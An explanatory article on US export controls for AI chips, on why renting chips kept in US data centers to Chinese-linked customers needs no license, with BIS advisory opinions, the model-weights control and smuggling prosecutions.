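# Why renting AI chips inside the United States falls outside US export controls

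## How US chip export controls work and what renting computing power means

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules about which advanced processors may leave the United States, where they may go and who may receive them. Developers use these chips to train and run large AI models. The rules mainly target China, so a seller needs a US government license to ship the chips to a Chinese company. For the most powerful chips, the government's stated policy is to presume that it will deny the license. But a cloud provider can rent the same company access to the same chips over the internet without an export license, as long as the chips stay in the United States.

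### BIS, ECRA and the EAR

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. As BIS explains in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is, in short, sending an item out of the United States, or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country.

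ECRA also lets BIS issue a final rule without giving notice or taking comments beforehand. Chip rules can therefore change overnight, and several have.

The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under ECRA. An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the main categories in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026): everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign-made goods with enough US content, and certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The regulations exclude some items, but a chip in a Texas data center is subject to the EAR, and so are ordinary goods there, such as office chairs. A license can be required only if one of the three regulated events also occurs.

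### How an item comes to need a license

Whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The exporter first classifies the item. The EAR include a list of controlled goods, software and technology, in which each entry has a short code. AI chips fall mainly under 3A090 and the servers containing them under 4A090, and together these are the "advanced computing items". The rules sort chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

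Whether an item needs an export license depends on its destination as well as its classification. For advanced computing items, the most important destinations are the countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and the chip rules usually list Macau alongside it.

An export can require a license because of who receives it, even if the destination country alone would not trigger the requirement. Exporters need a license for transactions involving the foreign parties named on BIS's Entity List. For AI chips, a headquarters test also treats a company as belonging to the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the license requirement still applies when a company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate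 parent there, takes delivery in another country. A shipment to a Chinese company's office in Frankfurt therefore needs a license, though a shipment of the same chips to a German firm in the city may not.

The last set of rules covers end use. An exporter needs a license for almost any item, however ordinary, that it knows will go into weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence work in certain countries. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), points out that these rules depend on knowledge, unlike the rules on classification and the Entity List, which an exporter can break unknowingly. It adds that the EAR's definition of knowledge includes "reason to know" and awareness of a high probability. In July 2025 BIS settled a case on that basis with a corporate penalty of $140 million.

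An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. The regulations also contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions for defined situations.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS first controlled exports of advanced AI chips, and of computers containing them, in a rule of October 7, 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It reinforced that rule with two more on October 17, 2023, described in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, and the headquarters test followed on November 17, 2023. On December 2, 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, according to the law firm Covington's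 *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit under the limits, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS wrote the new licensing policy into the EAR on January 15, 2026. Its latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, formally rescinds the AI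 Diffusion Rule and adds controls on chips for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts", in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What a customer rents

The trade term for renting computing power is infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. A customer rents processors, storage and networking, and controls them over a network. The provider owns or leases the chips, houses, powers and cools them, and replaces them when they fail. The customer gets an account that lets it use some number of servers for anywhere from an hour to several years. It installs its own software, loads its own data, and starts and stops its own programs. The provider can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, but generally not what the customer is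 computing.

A company that rents a few thousand chips to train a language model uploads its training code, a large body of text, and perhaps an earlier version of the model to start from. During training, its engineers send commands, which amount to very little data, and receive logs and measurements that show whether the model is improving. At the end, the company can download the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that make up the finished model. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the file is about 140 gigabytes. The company can keep using the model on other hardware, anywhere, after the rental ends. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a classification for AI model weights, but the November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes.

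So code, data and commands travel to the data center, and results travel back. The chips stay in their racks throughout.

Renting also covers running a model after it has been trained. A company can load its own finished model onto rented chips and have it answer customers' questions, which engineers call inference. In its January 2026 rule, BIS likewise refers to "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)".

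With software as a service, the provider instead supplies a finished application, such as a payroll system or a photo editor, and runs it on its own servers. The customer enters data and gets results without choosing the program, and usually without knowing what chips it runs on. Paying for a finished model's answers is similar. The customer sends a question to a model that a developer has already trained, and receives text, images or computer code. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse some requests or close the account. Some developers offer something in between by letting customers adjust a model with their own data. But a customer who rents chips can build and keep its own model rather than just use someone else's, which is why the policy dispute is mostly about IaaS.

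Colocation is easy to confuse with IaaS because both involve paying to use somebody else's data center. In colocation, the customer buys the chips and rents only the floor space, power and cooling. It could later sell the chips or ship them away, which an IaaS customer can't do because it never owns them.

Rental already matters under the EAR when a seller exports the chips first. In May 2025 guidance quoted by Morgan Lewis, BIS told exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a customer that offers IaaS cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. Under the January 2026 rule, a license applicant must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. In both cases there is a shipment to license, and the exporter or BIS considers the renters when making a decision about it.

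### Four transactions

An example with three companies makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. The parent is an AI company headquartered in Beijing. The subsidiary is a company that the parent owns and has incorporated in Delaware. The provider is a US cloud company with a data center in Texas full of advanced AI chips. Neither the parent nor the subsidiary is on the Entity List, and both want the chips for ordinary commercial AI work, with no weapons or military intelligence use in view. As of December 2026, four possible deals between them come out as follows:

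- (a) The provider ships chips to the parent in China. It needs a license.
- (b) The subsidiary buys chips and keeps them in Texas. Nobody needs an export license.
- (c) The subsidiary rents the provider's chips in Texas. Nobody needs an export license.
- (d) The parent's engineers in Beijing rent the Texas chips directly. Nobody needs an export license.

The controls were written for transactions like (a), and how BIS treats them now depends on the chip. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. Even for an H200, the applicant must show, among other things, that US customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of the chip to China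 and Macau will not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country. Because the rule relaxed the policy only for end users located in China or Macau, an H200 for the parent's Beijing office gets case-by-case review, while the same chip for the parent's Frankfurt office faces a presumption of denial.

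The license requirement makes exports harder but does not ban them, and BIS has granted many of these licenses. It approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent alone accounted for 150,000. Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the chip to China.

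For (b), the headquarters test does not require a license, because the subsidiary is in Texas and, according to BIS, the requirement applies to "all destinations outside the United States". The test would cover the same subsidiary abroad, since its ultimate parent is Chinese. If the subsidiary later sends the chips to Beijing, or to a sister company in Frankfurt, that shipment is an export and needs a license. A seller who knows from the start that the subsidiary means to smuggle the chips out also violates the EAR, which forbid selling an item with the knowledge that a violation is about to occur.

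In (c) and (d) nobody buys or moves a chip. Latham & Watkins wrote in March 2026 that the controls had generally not stopped users in countries such as China from reaching chips in the United States remotely. The November rule tightened the controls for some data centers abroad. But in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS attached the new license requirement to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, and in a press release (2026) it described the target as data centers "in third countries". The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The conclusion that (c) and (d) still need no license is an inference from the rule's scope, but a fairly secure one, because a chip that stays in Texas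 undergoes none of those three events.

The two rentals differ in who signs the contract and where the engineers work. In (c), the customer is a US company, whose staff may work in California or log in from Beijing. In (d), the customer is the Chinese parent itself. These differences do not currently affect whether a license is required.

The chip's power doesn't bring a rental inside the United States under export controls either. The TPP limit of 21,000 and the conditions on supply and testing are rules for licensing exports. A Chinese company can therefore rent the newest chips the provider has in Texas, even if the most powerful chip it could hope to import is an H200.

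## What the law counts as an export, and why a domestic sale is not one

Neither the Delaware subsidiary's purchase nor its rental requires a license, because of how the law defines an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer. These definitions depend mostly on where an item is and where it goes. The buyer's nationality and the chip's power hardly matter until one of these events takes place, after which they matter a great deal.

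### The three definitions

ECRA's chapter in the U.S. Code (2020) defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. A chip is a commodity, and its design files are technology, a term that covers information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

Under the act, an export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" in any manner, whether by container ship, in a suitcase or as an email attachment. The term also includes releasing "technology or source code relating to the item" to a foreign person inside the United States. Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Such a release is a "deemed export" under the EAR, because the law treats the information as if it had gone to the foreign person's own country, even though it stayed in the United States.

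A reexport consists of the same acts performed abroad, including the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user "within the same foreign country", so selling servers in Texas is not an in-country transfer.

The EAR contain the same three definitions with some detail added. Under BIS's *Part 734*, as of August 17, 2026, a deemed export can involve source code "but not object code", the compiled form that a computer runs. Moving an item between US states and territories is not an export, so a server can go from Texas to Puerto Rico or Guam without a license. BIS adopted most of this wording in June 2016, partly to match the State Department's rules on arms exports (BIS 2016). The definitions are two years older than ECRA and six years older than the first controls on AI chips.

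The statute and the regulations define "export" differently, which could matter later. ECRA's definition begins with "includes", which leaves room for acts that Congress did not list. (CustomsMobile's stored copy of the section from February 2026 has the same wording.) The EAR's definition uses "means", so its list is complete until BIS amends it.

### Jurisdiction without a regulated event

BIS has jurisdiction over every advanced chip in a Texas data center, but it doesn't follow that BIS must approve what happens to those chips. In Part 734, BIS warns readers not to confuse jurisdiction with a requirement for approval.

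Under BIS's *Part 736*, a transaction needs no license unless the regulations "affirmatively state such a requirement". The first of the part's ten general prohibitions, which implements the control list, forbids unlicensed exports of certain listed items "to another country" and unlicensed reexports. General Prohibition Five, which covers forbidden end users and end uses, applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Neither prohibition requires a license for a sale between two firms in Texas. This describes the regulations as of November 28, 2026, nine days after the rule on data centers abroad took effect.

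So BIS has jurisdiction over the chips in Texas, but there is no export for which it could require a license. If someone ships the chips abroad, that export may need one.

Two of the other prohibitions apply to some conduct inside the United States. General Prohibition Four concerns denial orders, which BIS can issue against a named person as a penalty or to prevent an imminent violation. An order can forbid other people from dealing with that person, including "some transfers within a single country, either in the United States or abroad", so a Texas seller has to check whether its buyer is subject to one. General Prohibition Seven restricts US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction and certain military intelligence work, and it covers contracts and services as well as goods. Neither prohibition creates a general license requirement for selling chips to Chinese-owned companies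 for commercial use.

### The argument in steps

With those exceptions set aside, the case for an unlicensed domestic sale runs as follows:

1. The chips stay in the United States. Nobody ships them out, and nobody can reexport them, because a reexport begins in a foreign country.
2. A change of owner or user is an in-country transfer only when it happens within a foreign country.
3. Releasing something to a foreign person inside the United States is an export only if the thing released is technology or source code. Hardware is neither.
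4. So a sale or rental of chips that stay in Texas is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and the chip rules require no license for it.

The first premise is a fact about particular chips, and it can stop being true at any time. The second and third are interpretations of the law, which only BIS or Congress can change. The argument for rentals also assumes that the computing itself is not an item leaving the country, and BIS has long treated computing as a service.

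### Chips that later move to Canada

Suppose the subsidiary buys a thousand chips, runs them in Texas for a year and then trucks them to Toronto. The purchase doesn't require a license. But trucking the chips into Canada is an export, and under the headquarters test the subsidiary needs a license for it.

Once the chips are in Toronto, BIS needs a basis for jurisdiction other than their location, such as their US origin. If it has one, a sale to another company in Toronto is an in-country transfer, and a shipment from Toronto to Beijing is a reexport, according to BIS guidance for companies abroad. Each could need its own license.

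Under Part 734, an export that passes through one country on the way to another counts as an export to the final destination. If a seller trucks chips from Texas to Canada and plans from the start to send them on to Beijing, they are exports to China when they leave Texas, even if the seller describes the shipment as an export to Canada.

Chips sold inside the United States have not been exported as long as they stay there, but a lawful purchase does not give the buyer a right to take them abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had gone on to lease or sell advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. If the chips were physically sent there, each shipment was an export, whether the chips were leased or sold. If the Southeast Asian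 firms used the chips remotely while they stayed in the United States, nobody exported the hardware.

A customer that trains a model in Texas and downloads it in Beijing moves the model's weights out of the United States, while the chips stay in Texas. ECRA's definition of an export covers transmission as well as shipment, so the download is an export. But because the EAR no longer have a classification for model weights, it needs a license only if some other rule applies to the file.

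### A resale between two users in Texas

Suppose a Houston startup sells 500 AI servers to the Chinese-owned subsidiary across town. The servers now have a new end user and probably a new end use. If both firms were in Frankfurt, this would be an in-country transfer, and the seller would need a license because of the buyer's Chinese parent. The EAR have no equivalent category for a sale within the United States.

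BIS enforces the rule on transfers abroad even for ordinary goods. LexBlog describes a BIS case alleging that Exyte China "caused, counseled, procured, or aided" 13 transfers between March 2021 and March 2022. In each, a supplier or distributor based in China provided goods to the Beijing arm of the chipmaker SMIC, which is on the Entity List. The goods fell under EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but don't appear on the control list. Selling low-technology equipment within Beijing can therefore break US export rules, even though Nvidia's best chips can be sold within Houston without a license.

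The drafters probably did not overlook domestic sales, because BIS already regulates domestic changes of ownership for spacecraft. Under Part 734, a person in the United States who transfers "registration, control, or ownership" of a spacecraft to a person in China, or to a Chinese national, has exported it, even if the spacecraft does not move. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50* shows that the State Department's arms rules treat aircraft, vessels and satellites in a similar way. Neither clause includes chips, which is good evidence that the second premise is a correct reading of the current rules.

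BIS has so far written no clause like the spacecraft one for AI chips, and it is hard to predict whether one would survive a legal challenge. Such a clause might cover some rentals as well as sales, since a cloud customer arguably has "control" of the servers it rents. BIS could point out that ECRA's definition of "export" is open-ended and that the spacecraft clause already goes beyond the acts Congress listed. A company challenging the clause could point out that Congress dealt with changes of end user separately, in the definition of an in-country transfer, which uses "means" rather than "includes" and covers only changes within a foreign country. The company could then argue that BIS was using the word "export" to regulate what Congress had left out.

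### A Chinese engineer who sees controlled source code

The third premise depends on the difference between a machine and information about it. At the Texas data center, an employee might open a file of source code on a screen and explain it to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If sending that code to China would need a license, so does showing it to the engineer in Texas. Part 734 counts "visual or other inspection" as a release when it reveals technology or source code, and conversation can be a release too, even if nobody copies anything.

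The result depends on the engineer's legal status. A lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person under ECRA, so there is no deemed export if the engineer has a green card. BIS goes by a foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, and the colleague would need a license only if the rules required one for Canada. Giving the engineer only the compiled program is also not a deemed export, but emailing that program to Beijing would be an ordinary export.

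The engineer can walk into the server hall, replace a failed board and start a training run on the newest chips in the building. This access to the hardware is not a release, because the definition of a release does not cover hardware. An inspection would count as a release if it revealed controlled technology, for example if the engineer took a chip apart and learned protected details of its design. Even then, the export would be of the design information, not the chip.

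Similarly, under Part 734, a person who hands over a password or decryption key may need authorization if they know that it will lead to an unauthorized release of technology or software. That provision can apply to a login that opens a folder of controlled chip designs, but not to one that only lets a customer run programs on rented chips, because the customer receives the programs' output and doesn't learn how to build the chips. The third premise therefore still holds, but a cloud provider that also gives customers controlled technical files can't rely on it for those files.

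### Selling to a buyer who plans to export

A seller can be liable for a domestic sale if it knows the buyer intends to violate export controls. General Prohibition Ten forbids selling, financing, storing, transporting or servicing an item, among other acts, with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. A lender, warehouse or trucking company with that knowledge can therefore be liable along with the seller.

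The enforcement rules in BIS's *Part 764* overlap with General Prohibition Ten but are slightly wider. General Prohibition Ten concerns items that have been or will be exported, reexported or transferred. Section 764.2(e) also covers any item "otherwise subject to the EAR", which includes every chip in Texas. A domestic sale of those chips needs no license, but the seller violates the EAR, even before any export takes place, if it knows that the buyer means to ship them to China without one. Other paragraphs of section 764.2 cover aiding or attempting a violation, conspiring, and evading the rules.

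Most disputes about domestic sellers are therefore mainly about what the seller knew. Since knowledge under the EAR includes "reason to know", a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask. BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination, user or use. A buyer's Chinese parent is weak evidence by itself, because the subsidiary can lawfully use the chips in Texas. An order for AI servers from a company with no data center and no evident use for them is much stronger evidence.

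These rules also apply to data center operators, but only in connection with some other violation. If a colocation operator learns that a customer is about to send its servers to Beijing without a license, it may break the rules by continuing to store or service them. Merely knowing that the customer's engineers log in from Beijing does not create the same liability, because their use of the Texas chips is not in itself a violation under current law.

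Willful violations are crimes, and an individual can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China unlawfully (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

### The Houston prosecution

A Houston case shows how a purchase that looks lawful can turn into an illegal export. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, in an investigation that prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper. The smugglers exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China notes that officials announced the pleas in December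 2025, the same day the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

The chips began as domestic purchases. Some participants bought them from US suppliers, according to court filings described in FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Lenovo, one of the suppliers, told The Wire China that its part was a "standard U.S. domestic sale" and that the buyer had used false paperwork. Prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse then replaced the Nvidia markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN", according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

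Hsu faced up to ten years in prison on a smuggling charge and five on a charge of export violations, Covering Katy News reported. Both maximums are below the 20 years possible under ECRA's own criminal provision. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which could reduce the sentence, and the court set sentencing for February 18, 2026. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the pleas along with the arrests of two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Prosecutors charged both men, who have pleaded not guilty.

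If Lenovo's account is right, it was deceived and did not know about the violation. In a Florida case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States, including the seller, a US citizen named Brian Raymond who supplied the chips. According to the indictment, as Fortune (2025) describes it, the buyers found customers in China and ordered the chips through a Tampa front company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors say Janford had never completed a real estate deal, according to EconoTimes. The counts include conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and money laundering, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Raymond did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. In December 2026,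 a Tampa man who had used the fake real estate office pleaded guilty to export violations, as Axelbank reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026).

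## Why BIS treats cloud computing as a service and not an export

The case for an unlicensed rental in Texas also depends on the assumption that computing time is not itself an item leaving the country. BIS has taken that view since January 2009, long before companies rented whole data centers to train language models. It did so first in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the EAR to facts a company has described, and built on it with two more letters, in 2011 and 2014.

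For years companies had little guidance besides these advisory opinions. Braverman and Wong (2013) noted in *Cloud Computing* that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that no other major US export agency had issued formal guidance on it. An advisory opinion has limited legal weight because it answers one company and relies on that company's account of the facts. But BIS publishes the letters it thinks are of general interest, and its *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three in May 2026.

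### January 2009: computing capacity

In October 2008 a company asked BIS five questions about selling "computational capacity" over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on the provider's computers. The company said that it could not see which applications they ran, and that cloud software assigned work to whichever machines were free. BIS (2009) answered the questions in a letter.

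BIS said that the service is not subject to the EAR when the provider only runs the customer's programs, because the provider then doesn't ship or transmit a commodity, software or technology to the user. This goes further than saying that the service needs no license. The service falls outside the EAR even though the chips it runs on, in a Texas data center for example, are subject to them.

The EAR's limits on US persons' support for weapons work still applied to cloud providers. In 2009 a US person needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS said that providing computing capacity could be such a service. It also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might separately require a license.

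BIS's answer about who exports a customer's results is harder to follow. The EAR defined an exporter as a person in the United States who has a principal party's authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. A principal party receives the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that when a customer sends its data or results out of the country, the customer gets that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But the letter assumed that the customer was abroad, and a person abroad can't meet the definition either, so on a literal reading there was no exporter.

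Braverman and Wong took the letter to mean that the customer is generally responsible. BIS probably intended this, since the letter refers to cases where "the user exports data". The Delaware subsidiary easily fits the definition if it sends files from Texas to Beijing, but the Beijing parent doesn't if it rents directly, and the letter doesn't resolve that case.

BIS already restricted some remote use of computers in 2009. A license exception called APP let companies export certain computers without a license, on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access them "either physically or computationally". BIS said this condition still applied if the foreign buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, but not if a customer's work might run on many machines and nobody could tell which. The condition covered only computers exported under the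 exception, so it does not apply to chips that have never left the United States.

The company's last question was whether a provider must ask about a customer's nationality. BIS said no, because the service is not subject to the EAR. The missile rule depended on where the work took place, and a provider that knew a user would be involved in missile activities had to consider the user's location. Otherwise, the provider could ignore both nationality and location. DeButts (2014) summarized that a provider has no duty to police what happens on its servers but is still answerable for what it knows.

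BIS warned that different facts might produce different obligations, and an AI company's rental today differs in some ways. A customer may reserve thousands of particular servers for months, so the provider often knows which machines the customer is using. That would weaken the answer about license exception APP. It doesn't change the main answer, however large the job is, because that answer depends on the provider sending nothing to the customer.

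### January 2011: the provider's foreign staff

Customers sometimes store controlled technology, such as the design files for an aircraft part, on rented servers. The provider's network administrators may be able to see those files, and some administrators are foreign nationals. Letting a foreign national see controlled technology would normally be a deemed export, so a provider asked BIS whether its administrators' access counted as one.

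BIS said in a January 11, 2011 letter that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors or screens customers' technology. It reasoned that the provider is not an "exporter," according to Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), which quotes the letter.

Clif Burns, who wrote the post, objected that a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export even if they are not an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection seems right, because the 2009 reasoning was about who benefits when a customer sends data abroad, which has little to do with an employer letting its own staff see a customer's files.

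BIS also did not say in the letter who makes the deemed export, if anyone does. Braverman and Wong concluded that the customer was the only remaining candidate, although customers usually don't know where the servers are or who maintains them. They advised customers to get written promises that the provider would keep controlled data in the United States and away from foreign employees. BIS did not address foreign employees who see such data in other circumstances.

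This weakness has only a limited effect on chip rentals because the 2011 letter is about secrets in customers' files. If BIS withdrew the letter, providers might have to limit which employees could open some of those files, but renting the chips would still fall outside the EAR under the 2009 letter.

### November 2014: software that stays on the server

The 2014 request concerned online stores where customers run applications on the seller's server without downloading them. Some applications contained encryption software that the seller needed a license to export to many foreign governments. The seller asked whether those governments could use the software through the cloud.

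In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered foreign users who run software on US servers. The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, while the program stays on the server. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" and so no basis for requiring a license.

This letter is the most relevant of the three to the Texas rentals because its customers would have needed a license to receive the item itself. The 2009 letter dealt with computing capacity in general and did not discuss such customers. If a government's remote use of restricted software is not an export of the software, it is hard to see why a Chinese company's remote use of a restricted chip would be an export of the chip.

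BIS extended the reasoning to servers abroad. Under a license exception, a seller could export the encryption software to a private company in most countries to set up a store there. If foreign governments then used the software through that store, that was not a reexport. BIS moved away from this approach for AI chips in November 2026, when it made the license for some shipments to foreign data centers depend on who will use the chips remotely.

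BIS also remarked in the letter that such an arrangement might involve an export of technology, but it did not explain what it meant. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS historically held that remote use of software on a US server was not an export as long as the foreign user could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

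### October 2023: BIS leaves the question open

None of these letters was about AI, and the chip controls of October 2022 gave BIS a reason to reconsider the letters. BIS received 43 relevant public comments on those controls. One commenter warned that China could get around the limits on supercomputers by sending its work to rented machines in other countries, "possibly including those in the United States". They asked BIS to clarify its intent, particularly given the 2009 and 2011 opinions.

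In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. It did not withdraw or reaffirm the opinions. It asked the public what further rules might be warranted for customers who use IaaS to develop large AI models with both civilian and military uses, and asked providers how they would know that a customer was developing one. This was hard to know, since the company behind the 2009 letter had said it couldn't see what its customers ran. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) pointed out that the rule itself put no restrictions on IaaS providers.

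Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised BIS not to control US companies that rent chips to Chinese customers. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argued that Chinese cloud companies with data centers outside China were the greater danger, and that the new headquarters test had already dealt with them. CSET also expected few Chinese companies to want chips through US providers as long as China was not far behind the rest of the world in computing performance. That second argument could go out of date, because Chinese companies will have more reason to rent if the chips they can get at home fall further behind. Another institute favored controls, but wanted to begin with military and intelligence users and "extremely large frontier AI training runs", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls,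 Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). It wanted reporting requirements first, so the government could learn which Chinese companies were using cloud services.

The exchange is good evidence that BIS did not believe the chip controls already covered rentals. If it had, it could have told the commenter so.

### What can still leave the country during a rental

The service classification covers the computing, but other things pass between a provider in Texas and a customer in Beijing, and some of them are items under the EAR:

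- Data. The customer can download results, logs and stored files. It is responsible for doing so lawfully, and needs a license only if the files contain something controlled, such as restricted technology. Ordinary training logs do not.
- Software. If the provider sends the customer a program to install, that is an export. Morgan Lewis warns that this can include a browser plug-in, or any routine that runs on the customer's own computer. Publicly available software is generally outside the EAR, which removes much of what AI engineers use.
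- Controlled technology. Private manuals, plans and technical advice can all count. A support engineer who helps the Beijing team log in probably reveals nothing restricted, but one who explains how to design a cluster of advanced chips might.
- The trained model. Downloading its weights is usually the purpose of the whole exercise.

Uploading files from Beijing to a US server is not an export, because the files are entering the United States. The customer may be exporting its own code when it downloads it to China, but this rarely requires a license. Model weights differ from other code and data because the EAR for a time had a license requirement specifically for them.

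### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The main threshold was 10²⁶ training operations.

Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or a sixteenth of the threshold. The control therefore targeted the largest training runs, and most companies that rented chips would never have come near the threshold.

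Suppose the Delaware subsidiary had rented enough chips in Texas to train a private model above the threshold. Under the rule, the rental would still have been a service, and the provider would have needed no export license. But the subsidiary would have needed one to send the finished weights to its parent in Beijing. The rule also warned US cloud providers that if a company with a foreign parent wanted to train such a model on American servers, they should consider the risk that the customer would export the weights without a license.

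By controlling the weights of the trained model, BIS restricted what a Chinese company could get from a US rental without reclassifying the rental as an export. A company could still keep the model in Texas and let users in China send it questions, and the control did not cover developers who publish their weights for anyone to download.

The control never had a practical effect. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, according to JD Supra (2025). BIS decided that month not to enforce it, and the classification remained in the regulations, unused, until the November 2026 rule removed it.

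As a result, neither renting the chips nor exporting the weights requires a license under that control today. The Beijing parent can rent the chips in Texas, train a model of any size and download it. Under other rules, the customer may still need a license to send the weights to a company on the Entity List, for example, or for use in a weapons program. But no rule requires a license simply because the model is powerful.

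### Whether using a chip is the same as having one

Many people find this result absurd, and they object specifically to the service classification. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, written when BIS issued its 2014 opinion, gives the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on a US server and uses it just as if it were installed at home. Similarly, a Chinese company that runs the same code on the same data gets essentially the same model from a thousand rented AI chips in Texas as from a thousand of its own in Beijing.

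The purpose of the controls strengthens the objection. BIS explained in the 2023 rule that advanced chips matter because companies can use them to train AI models that can help improve weapons and surveillance systems. If the danger comes from the model, it seems to matter little where the chips are during training.

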